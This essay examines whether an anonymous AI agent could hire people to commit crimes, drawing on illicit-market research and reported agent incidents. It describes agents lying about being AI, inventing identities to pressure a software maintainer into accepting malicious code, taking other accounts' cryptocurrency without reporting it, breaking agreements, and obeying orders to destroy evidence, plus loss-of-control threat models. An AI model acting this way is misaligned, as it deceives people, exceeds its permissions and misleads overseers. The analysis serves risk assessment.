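# Could an Anonymous AI Agent Recruit Human Criminals?

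## The question and how to test it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, messages and payments, with little human direction. By September 2026, such systems had made headlines for hacking without supervision, according to PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). An agent can look for a stranger, write to him, bargain with him and, if it has money, pay him, but it cannot drive a car or break a window. An old argument in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, is that this limit is weaker than it looks because software can pay people to do physical tasks.

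Applied to crime, the argument implies that an agent could hide who or what it is and get people to commit violent or other illegal acts for it. A provider is a person or group that agrees to carry out such an act for pay. An anonymous buyer is a client whose identity the provider cannot establish. The buyer could be an agent, a person, or a person using an agent.

The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives an early version of the argument, that AI systems could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or promises, and that these allies could rent property and servers for them. Many people have the opposite intuition, that AI can do little to the physical world unless someone puts it in a robot body. *Memetic Judo #2*, a reference text for debates about AI risk, argues against this intuition.

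Both sides were arguing about hypothetical machines until February 2026, when a website opened on which AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, under the slogan "Robots need your body". The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* judged that it was probably a joke. Within two weeks, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). That study notes that security planners have long assumed that attackers must find accomplices through slow and difficult channels, and argues that a labour market open to software weakens this assumption. It certainly does for errands, but people who sign up to run errands have not agreed to commit arson, so the ease of hiring them is little evidence that an agent could easily recruit arsonists.

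### Who is buying

A provider who reads an anonymous message may be unable to tell whether the buyer is a human or an AI agent, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone assessing the threat.

In the simplest case, a human uses an agent as a go-between. He wants the crime and provides the money, and the agent does the searching, writing and negotiating. Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reported on a cybercriminal who chose the aim and had a swarm of agents do the work of attacking more than 100 companies. Until recently this was unusual even among professional hackers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums up to January 2026, found that members who discussed agents mostly used them to automate tedious administrative tasks. An agent saves such a buyer time, but he is still involved in the crime, with a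 motive and a source of money, and police can arrest him.

An agent may also use illegal means to carry out a lawful instruction. *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* (Tom's Hardware) reported that, during a test, an OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency from someone else's account to finish its task. In another test, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Financial losses also seem to push agents towards illegal means. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) had agents run simulated small businesses and found that when the businesses lost money, the agents changed which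 tools they used, often choosing harmful ones such as dark-web activity. Because the businesses were simulated and the harmful options were readily available, the experiment is much better evidence of what an agent will choose than of what it could carry out. The owner of an agent that exceeds a lawful instruction also never wanted a crime, and can switch the agent off on finding out.

The last buyer is an agent with no human behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 the report said that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people might release a highly independent agent on purpose, so this could happen without an escape.

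In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) profiled such an agent as intelligence analysts profile a criminal group. The agent they describe gathers computing power, money and labour. It has no ideology, associates or communications network to trace, although in the early stages investigators could still trace it to the laboratory that built it. In June 2026 they knew of no confirmed case. Alspach mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed cases of models breaking out of their constraints, but this happened during the companies' own tests, so these are examples of an agent exceeding its instructions. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a leading model acting for itself would also have to copy or recreate its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and might then need a lot of specialised hardware to run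 on.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to whether an ownerless agent is possible, including persuasion, strategic deception and self-replication. It rated the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, a label for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The studies covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents have become much more capable since, so the rating is a better guide to the weaknesses of the tests than to what agents can do now.

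*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses an earlier division of AI-related crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. A man who sends an agent to find an arsonist commits a crime with AI. If the agent looks for one on its own initiative, that is a crime by AI, and it is unclear whom a court could punish.

### Recruits and the scale of the harm

A knowing recruit, such as someone who accepts money to set fire to a car, understands that the task is a crime. An unwitting recruit does a task that looks lawful without knowing its criminal purpose, like a courier who unknowingly delivers stolen goods. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) bases much of its legal argument on unwitting recruits.

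The courier and the arsonist pose different problems for a buyer. A courier who believes the parcel is ordinary has no reason to wonder whether the client is a police officer, and he will not ask for extra pay to cover the risk of prison. But he will only do things that look lawful, and he may go to the police if a task starts to look illegal. The arsonist will commit violence, but he knows he could be convicted, so he has reason to suspect that the client is a police officer and to ask for more pay.

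The scale of the harm matters as much as knowledge. One recruit with ordinary abilities may be enough to harm one victim in an evening, but catastrophic harm would need many recruits or people with rare skills, and both are hard to hire quietly. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has a 95% chance of keeping a secret and that their choices are independent. Twenty recruits would then all keep it about 36% of the time, and fifty about 8%. People with rare skills are hard to recruit because they are few, usually have employers and colleagues, and have other ways to earn a living. The scenario in Cold Takes depends on hundreds of millions of AI copies at work, with human allies who stay loyal over a long campaign, so proof that an agent could hire one arsonist would not show that this scenario is possible.

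### Why illegal trade is hard

Someone who pays an arsonist a deposit can't go to court if the arsonist disappears with it, as they could with a plumber. *Trusting the Untrustworthy* (Greene, 2024), a student's review of research on illicit markets, starts from this problem and adds two more.

One difficulty is unequal information. Greene uses the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. The seller knows the car's faults and the buyer does not, so buyers offer less, owners of good cars stop selling, and trade can collapse. In a criminal hire, neither side knows enough about the other. The buyer cannot tell whether the provider has the nerve or the skill, or intends to do the job at all. The provider cannot tell whether the buyer has the money and will keep quiet afterwards. The other difficulty is the police, since either party may be an officer or may be talking to one.

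Illegal trade still thrives, because the profits are high and people find substitutes for the law. Screening is whatever one side does to find out whether the other is trustworthy, able to pay or perform, and not police. A landlord who asks a tenant for payslips is screening. The landlord hopes to see a costly signal, an act that shows a hidden quality because someone without that quality would find it too expensive to imitate. A ten-year guarantee on a washing machine is a costly signal because the maker of a bad machine would go broke on repairs.

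If a stranger has no such signal to give, someone known may vouch for him, which means guaranteeing him and taking responsibility if the guarantee proves false. For example, a club member who brings a guest must pay the bill if the guest runs off. In criminal trade, an intermediary who connects buyer and provider often does the vouching.

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the job is complete, as a solicitor may hold a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that software that pays out automatically could take over this role and help agents recruit criminals, who might never learn that their employer was an AI. Their argument depends on the software being able to verify that the job was done, which is simple for the delivery of a file but much harder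 for an assault in a car park. They also acknowledge that the anonymity of such payments has limits.

All these devices have to work despite stings, which are police operations in which officers or informants pose as criminals or run a service that criminals use. An informant is a participant or acquaintance who passes information to police. An everyday example of a sting is the test purchase, in which police send a teenager into a shop to see whether the clerk will sell beer.

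An anonymous buyer starts at a disadvantage on most of these counts. Greene cites research that found drug dealers are more likely to cheat strangers than long-standing customers, and an anonymous buyer is by definition a stranger.

### Five conditions

A hire must meet five conditions to end in a crime. The table lists them in the order a buyer would encounter them.

| Condition | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
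|---|---|---|
| The agent can act as a client | Agents that make contact, negotiate and pay without a person stepping in | Agents that refuse, lose track of the plan or cannot get money |
| It passes the provider's checks | Providers who take jobs from strangers they never meet | Providers who insist on a meeting, a shared past or vouching |
| Both sides believe the deal will hold | Strangers who keep to their bargains through escrow or reputation | Disputes over payment that end the deal or lead to threats |
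| The provider does the job | Completed crimes that investigators trace to a remote client unknown to the perpetrator | Providers who take the money and vanish, or who try and fail |
| Police do not intercept it | Completed hires that police discovered only afterwards | Officers or informants among the people who answer |

All five must hold together, so the chance of success is a product. If *p*₁ is the chance that the agent can act as a client, *p*₂ the chance that it then passes the checks, and so on, the chance that the whole plan works is

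*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

and *P* can never be larger than the smallest of the five. An agent with a 90% chance at four links and a 5% chance at the remaining one succeeds about 3% of the time. (The figures are invented; nobody has measured the real ones.) This is why an impressive demonstration of the first condition, a fluent agent with money to spend, settles so little.

Two things complicate the simple arithmetic. First, the links are not independent. A provider who asks no questions is the easiest to get past but also the most likely to be a swindler or a police officer, so an easy second link may come with a fourth or fifth that is more likely to fail. Second, software can try repeatedly, which favours the agent. Fifty independent attempts, each with a 3% chance, would give nearly a four-in-five chance of at least one success. But real attempts cost money and are not independent.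 A swindler keeps the payment, and an approach to an undercover officer starts an investigation that may well reach the next attempt.

Different crimes should fail at different links. A seller of stolen passwords can deliver remotely and show a sample first, so the buyer can check the deal fairly easily. A real killer-for-hire risks decades in prison for one job and has strong reason to screen customers carefully. A fake one can cheat customers, who can hardly complain to the police. When an errand's purpose is concealed, the recruit sees nothing to check for, so the request mostly avoids screening. It is more likely to fail later, when the task begins to look wrong.

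The agreements and advertisements in the table don't show that anyone carried out a crime, and an advertisement alone doesn't show that anyone agreed to commit one. Court and police records overstate how often police intercept a hire, because they contain only the deals that police learned about. A client whom nobody identified may not appear in them.

### Evidence from human buyers

Nearly all research on criminal hiring concerns human clients. Campedelli asks whether theories of crime built for humans will be enough to explain what machines do. He is mainly interested in machines dealing with other machines, which is the harder case. In a criminal hire, the provider is still a human who has fears and needs money. If he cannot tell that his client is software, he has no reason to treat it differently from any other stranger. Findings about what providers demand of anonymous clients should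 therefore apply fairly well to AI clients.

Findings about the clients themselves are less likely to apply to an AI agent. People who order crimes get frightened or drunk, confide in friends, and change their minds. An agent may do none of this, and it has no prison sentence to fear. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an AI system outside human control might be impossible to deter or threaten. In most security planning, this is an advantage for the AI, but in a criminal deal it is partly a handicap. Greene describes the threat of violence as one of the things that enforce illegal bargains when no court can. A provider who suspects that he could never find or hurt his client therefore has less reason to expect payment.

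## What AI agents have done when they deal with people

To act as a client, an agent has to find someone who might do the job, keep up an identity, persuade and pay that person, and follow up. Agents have done most of these things, though mainly in tests or lawful dealings, and often with human help. The most famous example, from 2023, involved far more human help than the usual account suggests.

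### The TaskRabbit test

Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4, a research group called ARC Evals, since renamed METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one test, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help it past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. Articles such as Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* spread the story, and people often say that GPT-4 met an obstacle, thought of hiring a human and tricked him.

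*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' account of its own test, shows that the idea of hiring a human came from the researchers, not the model. They told GPT-4 at the start that it could not solve captchas and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a browser for the model, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, and was forgiving when its commands were ambiguous.

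Within those limits, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and sent him the details. About six minutes later, he had opened the account. Logging in required solving another captcha. GPT-4 proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either, so a researcher deleted that idea and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve captchas. The worker solved one and then asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. Without anyone suggesting an answer, the model reasoned that it should hide that it was an AI and make up an excuse, and the worker carried on. He got five stars and a 10% tip, but by then the captcha had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

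People provided the plan, the identity and the money, while GPT-4 handled the conversation and lied when it was useful. Vice reported that the testers found GPT-4 "ineffective" overall at acquiring resources or copying itself.

The worker's question was a simple form of screening, and one sentence satisfied him. He had little reason to press further, because the job looked harmless, it paid about $20, and he would have lost nothing if the client turned out to be software. Someone considering arson for a stranger has much more to lose from a false answer, so the test is weak evidence that the same excuse would work on a potential arsonist.

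### Invented identities

The TaskRabbit test was a staged demonstration, because ARC Evals set out to see a model hire someone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It mostly leaves out staged demonstrations, preferring behaviour that appeared while researchers were working on something else. The case of the invented identities at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, meets that standard, and it is much better evidence of what an agent will try on strangers than the TaskRabbit test is.

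In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the exercise 122 times. It left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

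In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them to run the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone.

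The agent chose whom to approach, researched them, invented people who would seem credible, kept up the pressure and adapted when someone grew suspicious. A dishonest client has to do little more than this. Another agent publicly posted instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, addressed to other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. An identity can therefore outlast the agent that created it, which matters in any trade where clients benefit from having a history.

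Mythos 5 broke the bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That is too often to dismiss as a fluke, but the rate is a poor guide to how often agents would do the same elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and some of the later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

Experts disagree about how much initiative the agents showed in the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind what they do: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." OpenAI likewise points out that the instructions told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried by the pattern of agents from several companies repeatedly taking routes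 that nobody authorised, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

AISI's findings give some support to both. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its remit, and a nearly impossible task may well push a model towards breaking rules. But in some runs the agent exceeded its remit despite having everything it needed. It had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

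Mitchell's explanation is more reassuring about ordinary use than about people who use agents to hire criminals. An agent asked to book a flight has not been given permission to attack anything. But someone who sends an agent to find an arsonist has already told it, in effect, that the rules do not apply, and will look for a model with few filters.

AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the scenario was fictional. The maintainer would have received the same messages either way. But the uncertainty makes it harder to predict how such an agent would behave in future, because an agent that deceives people it thinks are fictional might behave better when it knows they are real.

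A careful human and some useful habits stopped the attack. Maintainers of public software expect bad code from strangers and can read a change before they accept it. One member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI still judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A criminal provider has at least as much reason to be suspicious as a software maintainer, but he has nothing comparable to inspect. A reviewer could discover that the code was malicious by reading it, whoever sent it, but an offer of money for a crime reads the same whether it comes from a serious client, a fraud or a police officer.

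The agent's owner was slower to notice than the maintainer. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team spotted it on 28 July through general monitoring of its systems, then shut everything down within about an hour. An agent could contact a great many people in three days. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents at AI companies.

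AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but there is at least one milder case. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This tactic, if it works at all, works on people with a public reputation to protect, so it would be much less useful against a provider who hides his identity.

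Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some smaller incidents, a few of them on the websites of US government agencies. In some, its model Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In others, Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. These incidents resemble cutting corners more than crime, but they fit Hobbhahn's description of agents that take whatever route seems useful.

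### Striking a bargain

The agents at AISI were trying to get something without paying for it. A client also has to agree a price, and agents now do this competently when the stakes are low. For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, 69 of the company's employees each gave an agent a $100 budget and let it buy and sell for them. The agents, all versions of Claude, struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. In a parallel experiment that Anthropic kept secret from the participants, people whose agents ran on a stronger model got objectively better terms.

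The experiment involved almost none of the difficulties of a criminal deal. The participants had agreed to take part and worked for the same company, so anyone who failed to hand over a snowboard would have had to explain why to a colleague. The experiment shows that agents can negotiate and complete deals, but not that a stranger with something to fear would accept their offers.

Agents have also dealt with people over longer periods. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, discussed several of them in an interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter. One agent, Bengt, works in the company's office and has email, a phone, a camera, internet access and the ability to spend money. To train a face-recognition system, Bengt needed data that it could only get from people, so it traded them Amazon purchases for it. Another agent, Luna, runs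 a real shop in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026 with a starting budget of $100,000.

Such agents can also misjudge the people they deal with. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's lunchroom. It lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let mischievous employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to Latent Space, a human became the shop's chief executive for a while by manipulating an election.

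*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) looked for such weaknesses more systematically. The researchers gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer, and told them to help any researcher who asked. Over two weeks, twenty colleagues interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to exploit them. The study recorded ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behavior. Models have improved since the lunchroom shop, and agents told to be helpful are easier to exploit than agents told to be careful. Still, the agent could be fooled as well as the human recruit, though most discussion of this threat considers only the recruit. In a market full of swindlers, a persuasive but gullible agent could spend its whole budget on deposits for jobs that nobody intends to do.

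A client must also keep its side of the bargain. Vending Times (2026) reported on a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines on a San Francisco street and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, cautioned that it is unclear whether the models recognise such a setting as an experiment. If they behave similarly in real trade, a provider who works for an agent before being paid takes a considerable risk. But he would have no way to know this in advance, so the agent's broken promises are more likely to prevent a second job than the first.

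### Getting and holding money

An agent needs money to pay anyone, and the easiest way to get it is from a person. Marino and Juels list Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google among the companies that already let agents make purchases for their customers. These services help a human buyer more than an agent acting alone, because banks and card companies have to know who their customers are and can block a payment or freeze an account.

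Cryptocurrency removes that control. An agent needs only a pair of cryptographic keys to hold it, and software can generate these without a name, an address or a bank's consent. No company or government can normally halt or reverse a transfer. METR's tests of whether a model could survive on its own include setting up a Bitcoin wallet that is ready to send and receive payments.

The best-known agent with its own money is Terminal of Truths. People gave it a wallet containing a joke token associated with it. After someone told the agent about the token, it began promoting the token online, and its holding rose in value to more than $1 million. This shows that an agent can hold a large sum and help increase it. But people supplied the original stake, and few agents will have an audience eager to buy a token because an AI recommended it.

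Cryptocurrency also has drawbacks for a criminal buyer. The record of transactions is public and permanent, so investigators can study it, although it shows addresses instead of names. Identity checks often apply when someone exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money, although Marino and Juels note that enforcement is uneven. Nobody can reverse a payment, so a client who has paid a swindler can't get the money back, whereas a human client who paid by credit card could dispute the charge if he were willing to explain the purchase.

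An agent without money might also take someone else's. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this in a test, though the currency it took had no monetary value. It was working on a programming job that required it to deploy software on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network, and ran short of the currency needed for fees. It wrote a program to find accounts it could get into, took what it needed, finished the job and did not report what it had done.

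Nobody lost anything of value, and the agent may have taken that into account. Still, it considered the ethics of the act and went ahead. An owner who checks only whether an agent has finished its task would have seen a success and not learned where the funds came from.

### Willingness to take part in a crime

An agent able to do all this may still refuse, because developers train their models to decline harmful requests. A model that did so reliably would not hire anyone for a crime. In tests, whether models refuse has depended on the model and on how obvious the crime is from what it is shown.

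*Claude Coke*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, describes experiments in three phases. The first two dealt with the simulated businesses, which often went bankrupt through ordinary coordination failures, and with the tools the agents then used to recover the losses. The third tested whether agents with a browser would complete a simulated purchase when the page hid the illicit context. The published work covers 58 runs. In December 2026 the team reran all three phases with 16 newer models, two of which were "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse. The team's summary, which includes the new round, still describes harmful choices as frequent.

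The third phase is the most relevant to hiring someone. An agent that sees only a product, a price and a button may be unable to tell that it is doing wrong, and training it to refuse won't help if it doesn't recognise the situation. But all the purchases were simulated, so no seller could refuse, ask questions or disappear with the money.

In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real phones rather than in a simulation. They gave harmful requests to agents built on nine widely used models and had them carry out the tasks in 27 commercial apps. The agents seldom refused, and on average they completed 68.8% of the tasks. This is stronger evidence than any simulation that agents can get through ordinary commercial checks while doing something harmful. But people made all of the requests, so the study shows how agents behave as go-betweens,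 not whether they would want such things on their own account.

Models differ greatly. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers ran each model ten times through a scenario in which a simulated company's chief executive told an agent to hide evidence of fraud and violence.

| Model | Runs out of ten in which it obeyed |
|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 | 10 |
| Z.ai GLM 4.7 | 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 |
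| Grok-4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 |

Nova 2 mostly just deleted the messages, though it sometimes reasoned explicitly that it was committing a crime. In two runs, Grok-4 suppressed the evidence of fraud but left the evidence of violence intact.

Ten runs are too few to show that a model never obeys. A model that obeyed 20% of the time would refuse all ten requests in about 11% of tests. Newer models have also overtaken all of those in the table, and results from a company's earlier models don't reliably predict how its later ones will behave. Both Anthropic models in the table refused every time, but the agent that invented identities at AISI also ran on an Anthropic model.

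A person who wants to use an agent to hire criminals can choose its model, so the differences between models matter more than the average. If eight models refuse and one obeys, he will use the one that obeys, or he can skip the search and use an abliterated model, which has been modified to remove refusals. An agent acting on its own initiative is limited to the model it runs on, and if that model refuses to hire someone to hurt a person, the plan stops. Good refusal training by the leading companies therefore protects better against their own agents than against criminals who use agents.

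The wording and setting of a request can matter as much as its content. *VirtualCrime* (2026) had language models act out crimes in a simulation. In a side test, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to play an interrogator and ask questions about the records of those crimes. Under two framings of the task, Haiku failed to give a usable answer in any run, whichever model had produced the record. In the control version, it still refused between 83% and 92% of the time. The researchers concluded that Haiku was reacting to the framing in general. Refusing so broadly is safe in one sense, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

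The main simulation is also limited because its outcomes depended on simulated people. In one smuggling scenario, customs officers let a shipment through without a thorough check because they feared blame for a delay. Later, a defending crew detected the smugglers' boat and drove it off. Neither outcome is much evidence of how real people would behave.

An agent's training should make it more likely to refuse to hire an arsonist than an unwitting courier, because the arsonist has to be told what the job is. An agent can buy an item through an ordinary checkout page without recognising what it is for, but it can't easily ask a man to burn down a house without the request appearing in its own messages, where both the model and anyone monitoring it can read it. Refusals offer no protection if the buyer's model complies with such requests.

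Krook describes an agent that would make the plan, work out how many people it needed and delegate the physical tasks to them. None of the real cases he cites involves an agent hiring a criminal. In one, the chatbot Grok wrote a fraudulent email aimed at elderly people when researchers asked for it, which is help with a crime that a human would commit. He also cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic described as the first reported case orchestrated by AI, and the agent that published the attack on the matplotlib maintainer. Both are closer to an agent acting by itself.

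Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had logged 30 real incidents with autonomous agents since 2022. The article's examples are unauthorised deletions, computer intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. None involves hiring a criminal, but the article doesn't list every incident, and a public database would miss a successful anonymous hire. None of the people in the cases above, from the TaskRabbit worker to the software maintainer, knowingly agreed to commit a crime for an agent.

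## How sellers of illegal services screen their clients

Providers who know that the job is a crime have far more reason to check their clients than the TaskRabbit worker had. They want to know whether a client is a police officer, can pay, and will talk if caught. They will have worked for nothing if the client can't pay, but they may go to prison for years if the client is an officer or later confesses.

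A rough calculation shows how sure he needs to be. Let *F* be the fee, *L* the cost of an arrest to the provider in money terms, and *q* the chance that the client is an officer. Leaving all other risks aside, the job is worth taking only if

(1 − *q*) × *F* > *q* × *L*, which means *q* < *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose a seller is offered $5,000 and would pay $500,000 to avoid arrest. He should refuse if the chance that the client is an officer is above about 1%. For a petty offence, where he might pay only $20,000 to avoid arrest, he could accept a chance of up to 20% for the same fee. These figures are invented, but they show why a seller of violence needs to know much more about a stranger than a seller of stolen cigarettes does. The calculation applies only if the seller thinks about prison at all. A teenager who is sure he won't be caught puts *L* close to zero and may ask no questions.

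Some lawful work involves the same problem. Gambetta and Hamill (2005), in *Streetwise*, studied how taxi drivers decide which passengers to trust. They cite figures from the 1990s in which American taxi drivers were sixty times as likely as the average worker to be murdered on the job. Drivers still pick up strangers all day, because nearly everyone who hails a taxi only wants a ride. Someone who sells arson can't assume that nearly all the strangers who approach him are genuine customers.

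### How a signal separates real clients from fakes

The best-known account of how criminals decide whom to trust is *Codes of the Underworld*, by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In Gambetta's account, a provider has to infer qualities he cannot see, such as whether a client works for the police, from signs he can see. But once providers start trusting people who show a particular sign, police officers and swindlers have a reason to show it too. The sign therefore stays useful only if it is a "costly signal", one that is too expensive, difficult or risky for impostors to send.

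Saying that one is ready to deal fails this test, because anyone can say it. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a blog post on the book's first chapter, quotes Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who infiltrated two New York mafia families, as saying that everyone on the street is suspect until he proves himself.

The condition can be written in symbols. Let *b*₁ be what a genuine client gains from being believed and *c*₁ what the signal costs him, and let *b*₂ and *c*₂ be the same quantities for an impostor. The signal separates the two if

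*c*₁ < *b*₁ and *c*₂ > *b*₂

The genuine client then gains by sending the signal, while an impostor would lose by sending it and so does not. *Examining signals of trust in criminal markets online* (Holt, Smirnova and Hutchings, 2016) describes three possible states of a market. In the "equilibrium" condition, signals separate honest traders from dishonest ones. In the "uninformative" condition, both kinds send the same signals, so nobody can tell them apart. "Semi-sorting" falls between the two: some signals are reliable, but impostors can copy others.

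How reliable a signal is depends partly on the stakes. It would make no sense to trade honestly for three years just to steal $200, so a long record is good evidence that a trader won't run off with that amount. It is weaker evidence when a million dollars is at stake. The stakes also affect how much effort police will put into posing as criminals. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the RCMP, Canada's federal police, the organised crime researcher Paolo Campana recalls that the FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside the Bonanno family under a false name. Few police forces would spend six years trying to catch a man who sells cannabis to his neighbours, but they might do so to catch a killer. A provider of serious violence therefore can't safely rely on signals that are good enough for a small drug dealer.

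Providers developed their checks with human impostors in mind, but different things are hard for an AI agent. Waiting a year is difficult for a swindler who needs money and easy for software. A genuine human client can spend an hour meeting a provider at a café, which an agent can't do at all. A check that sorts humans well can therefore be too easy for an agent or impossible for it, and either way the result is weak evidence of whether the agent would be a reliable client.

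### Looking for the police officer

The criminologist Bruce Jacobs interviewed both drug dealers and undercover police. The 40 dealers were still selling crack on the street in a midwestern American city. They wanted as many customers as possible and each sale was over quickly, so they relied on mental shortcuts. They judged customers by their appearance and by how they asked for the drug, and tested them if they still had doubts. Holt and colleagues, summarising this work, add that dealers were extremely suspicious of strangers and paid attention to their speech and posture. For an earlier study, *Drugs and Deception* (1992), Jacobs had interviewed 35 current and former undercover narcotics agents about how they behave during drug deals.

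These interviews are good evidence that dealers screen customers and of what they look for, but much weaker evidence of how often dealers judge customers correctly. Dealers whose screening had failed badly were more likely to be in prison than in a sample of active dealers. A dealer who turns away a nervous customer also seldom learns whether that customer was a police officer.

Many of the cues used by the dealers Jacobs studied depend on a client's body or voice. Holt and colleagues point out that such cues are hard to read and easy to fake in writing. A provider who deals only by message therefore gives up much of what a street dealer relies on, whether the client is a human or an AI agent.

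A provider who looks for signs of a police officer should find none in an AI agent's messages, because the agent has no police identity to hide and no police habits to suppress. But the provider sees only the messages, so he cannot rule out an officer, who could have written the same ones or had an agent write them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point exactly:

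odds after the messages = odds before × (chance that an officer would send them ÷ chance that a genuine client would)

Suppose the provider thinks one in five strangers who ask for such a job is an officer, so the odds are 1 to 4. If an officer would be just as likely as a genuine client to send these messages, the fraction is 1 and the odds remain 1 to 4. The chance that he is dealing with an officer is still one in five, and in the first example above he needed it to be below about 1%. Truthfully saying that it is software would not help the agent, because an officer could say that too.

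The agent's main advantage is that it won't make the slips that sometimes expose undercover officers. Careful providers won't be reassured by this, because well-trained officers don't slip either, but careless ones may take it as proof that the client is safe.

A client who is not an officer can still lead the police to the provider. An agent won't panic under questioning or confess in exchange for a shorter sentence, so in that respect it is less likely than a person to give the provider away. But the company that runs the model, or the person who set up the agent, may have a complete record of the conversation. A provider who understood this might well prefer a human client, even one who frightens easily, because a defence lawyer can challenge a person's memory and motives much more easily than a stored message.

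### How gangs choose their recruits

Crack dealers had only moments to decide about a small sale, but gangs have reason to take more care because their recruits will learn their secrets. *Street Gang Recruitment* (Densley, 2012), which draws on two years of fieldwork with gang members in London, describes two problems gangs face. They can't directly observe the qualities they want in a recruit, so they look for visible signs of them. Police informants, rival gang members and people looking for adventure might copy those signs, so gangs prefer signs that are hard to fake.

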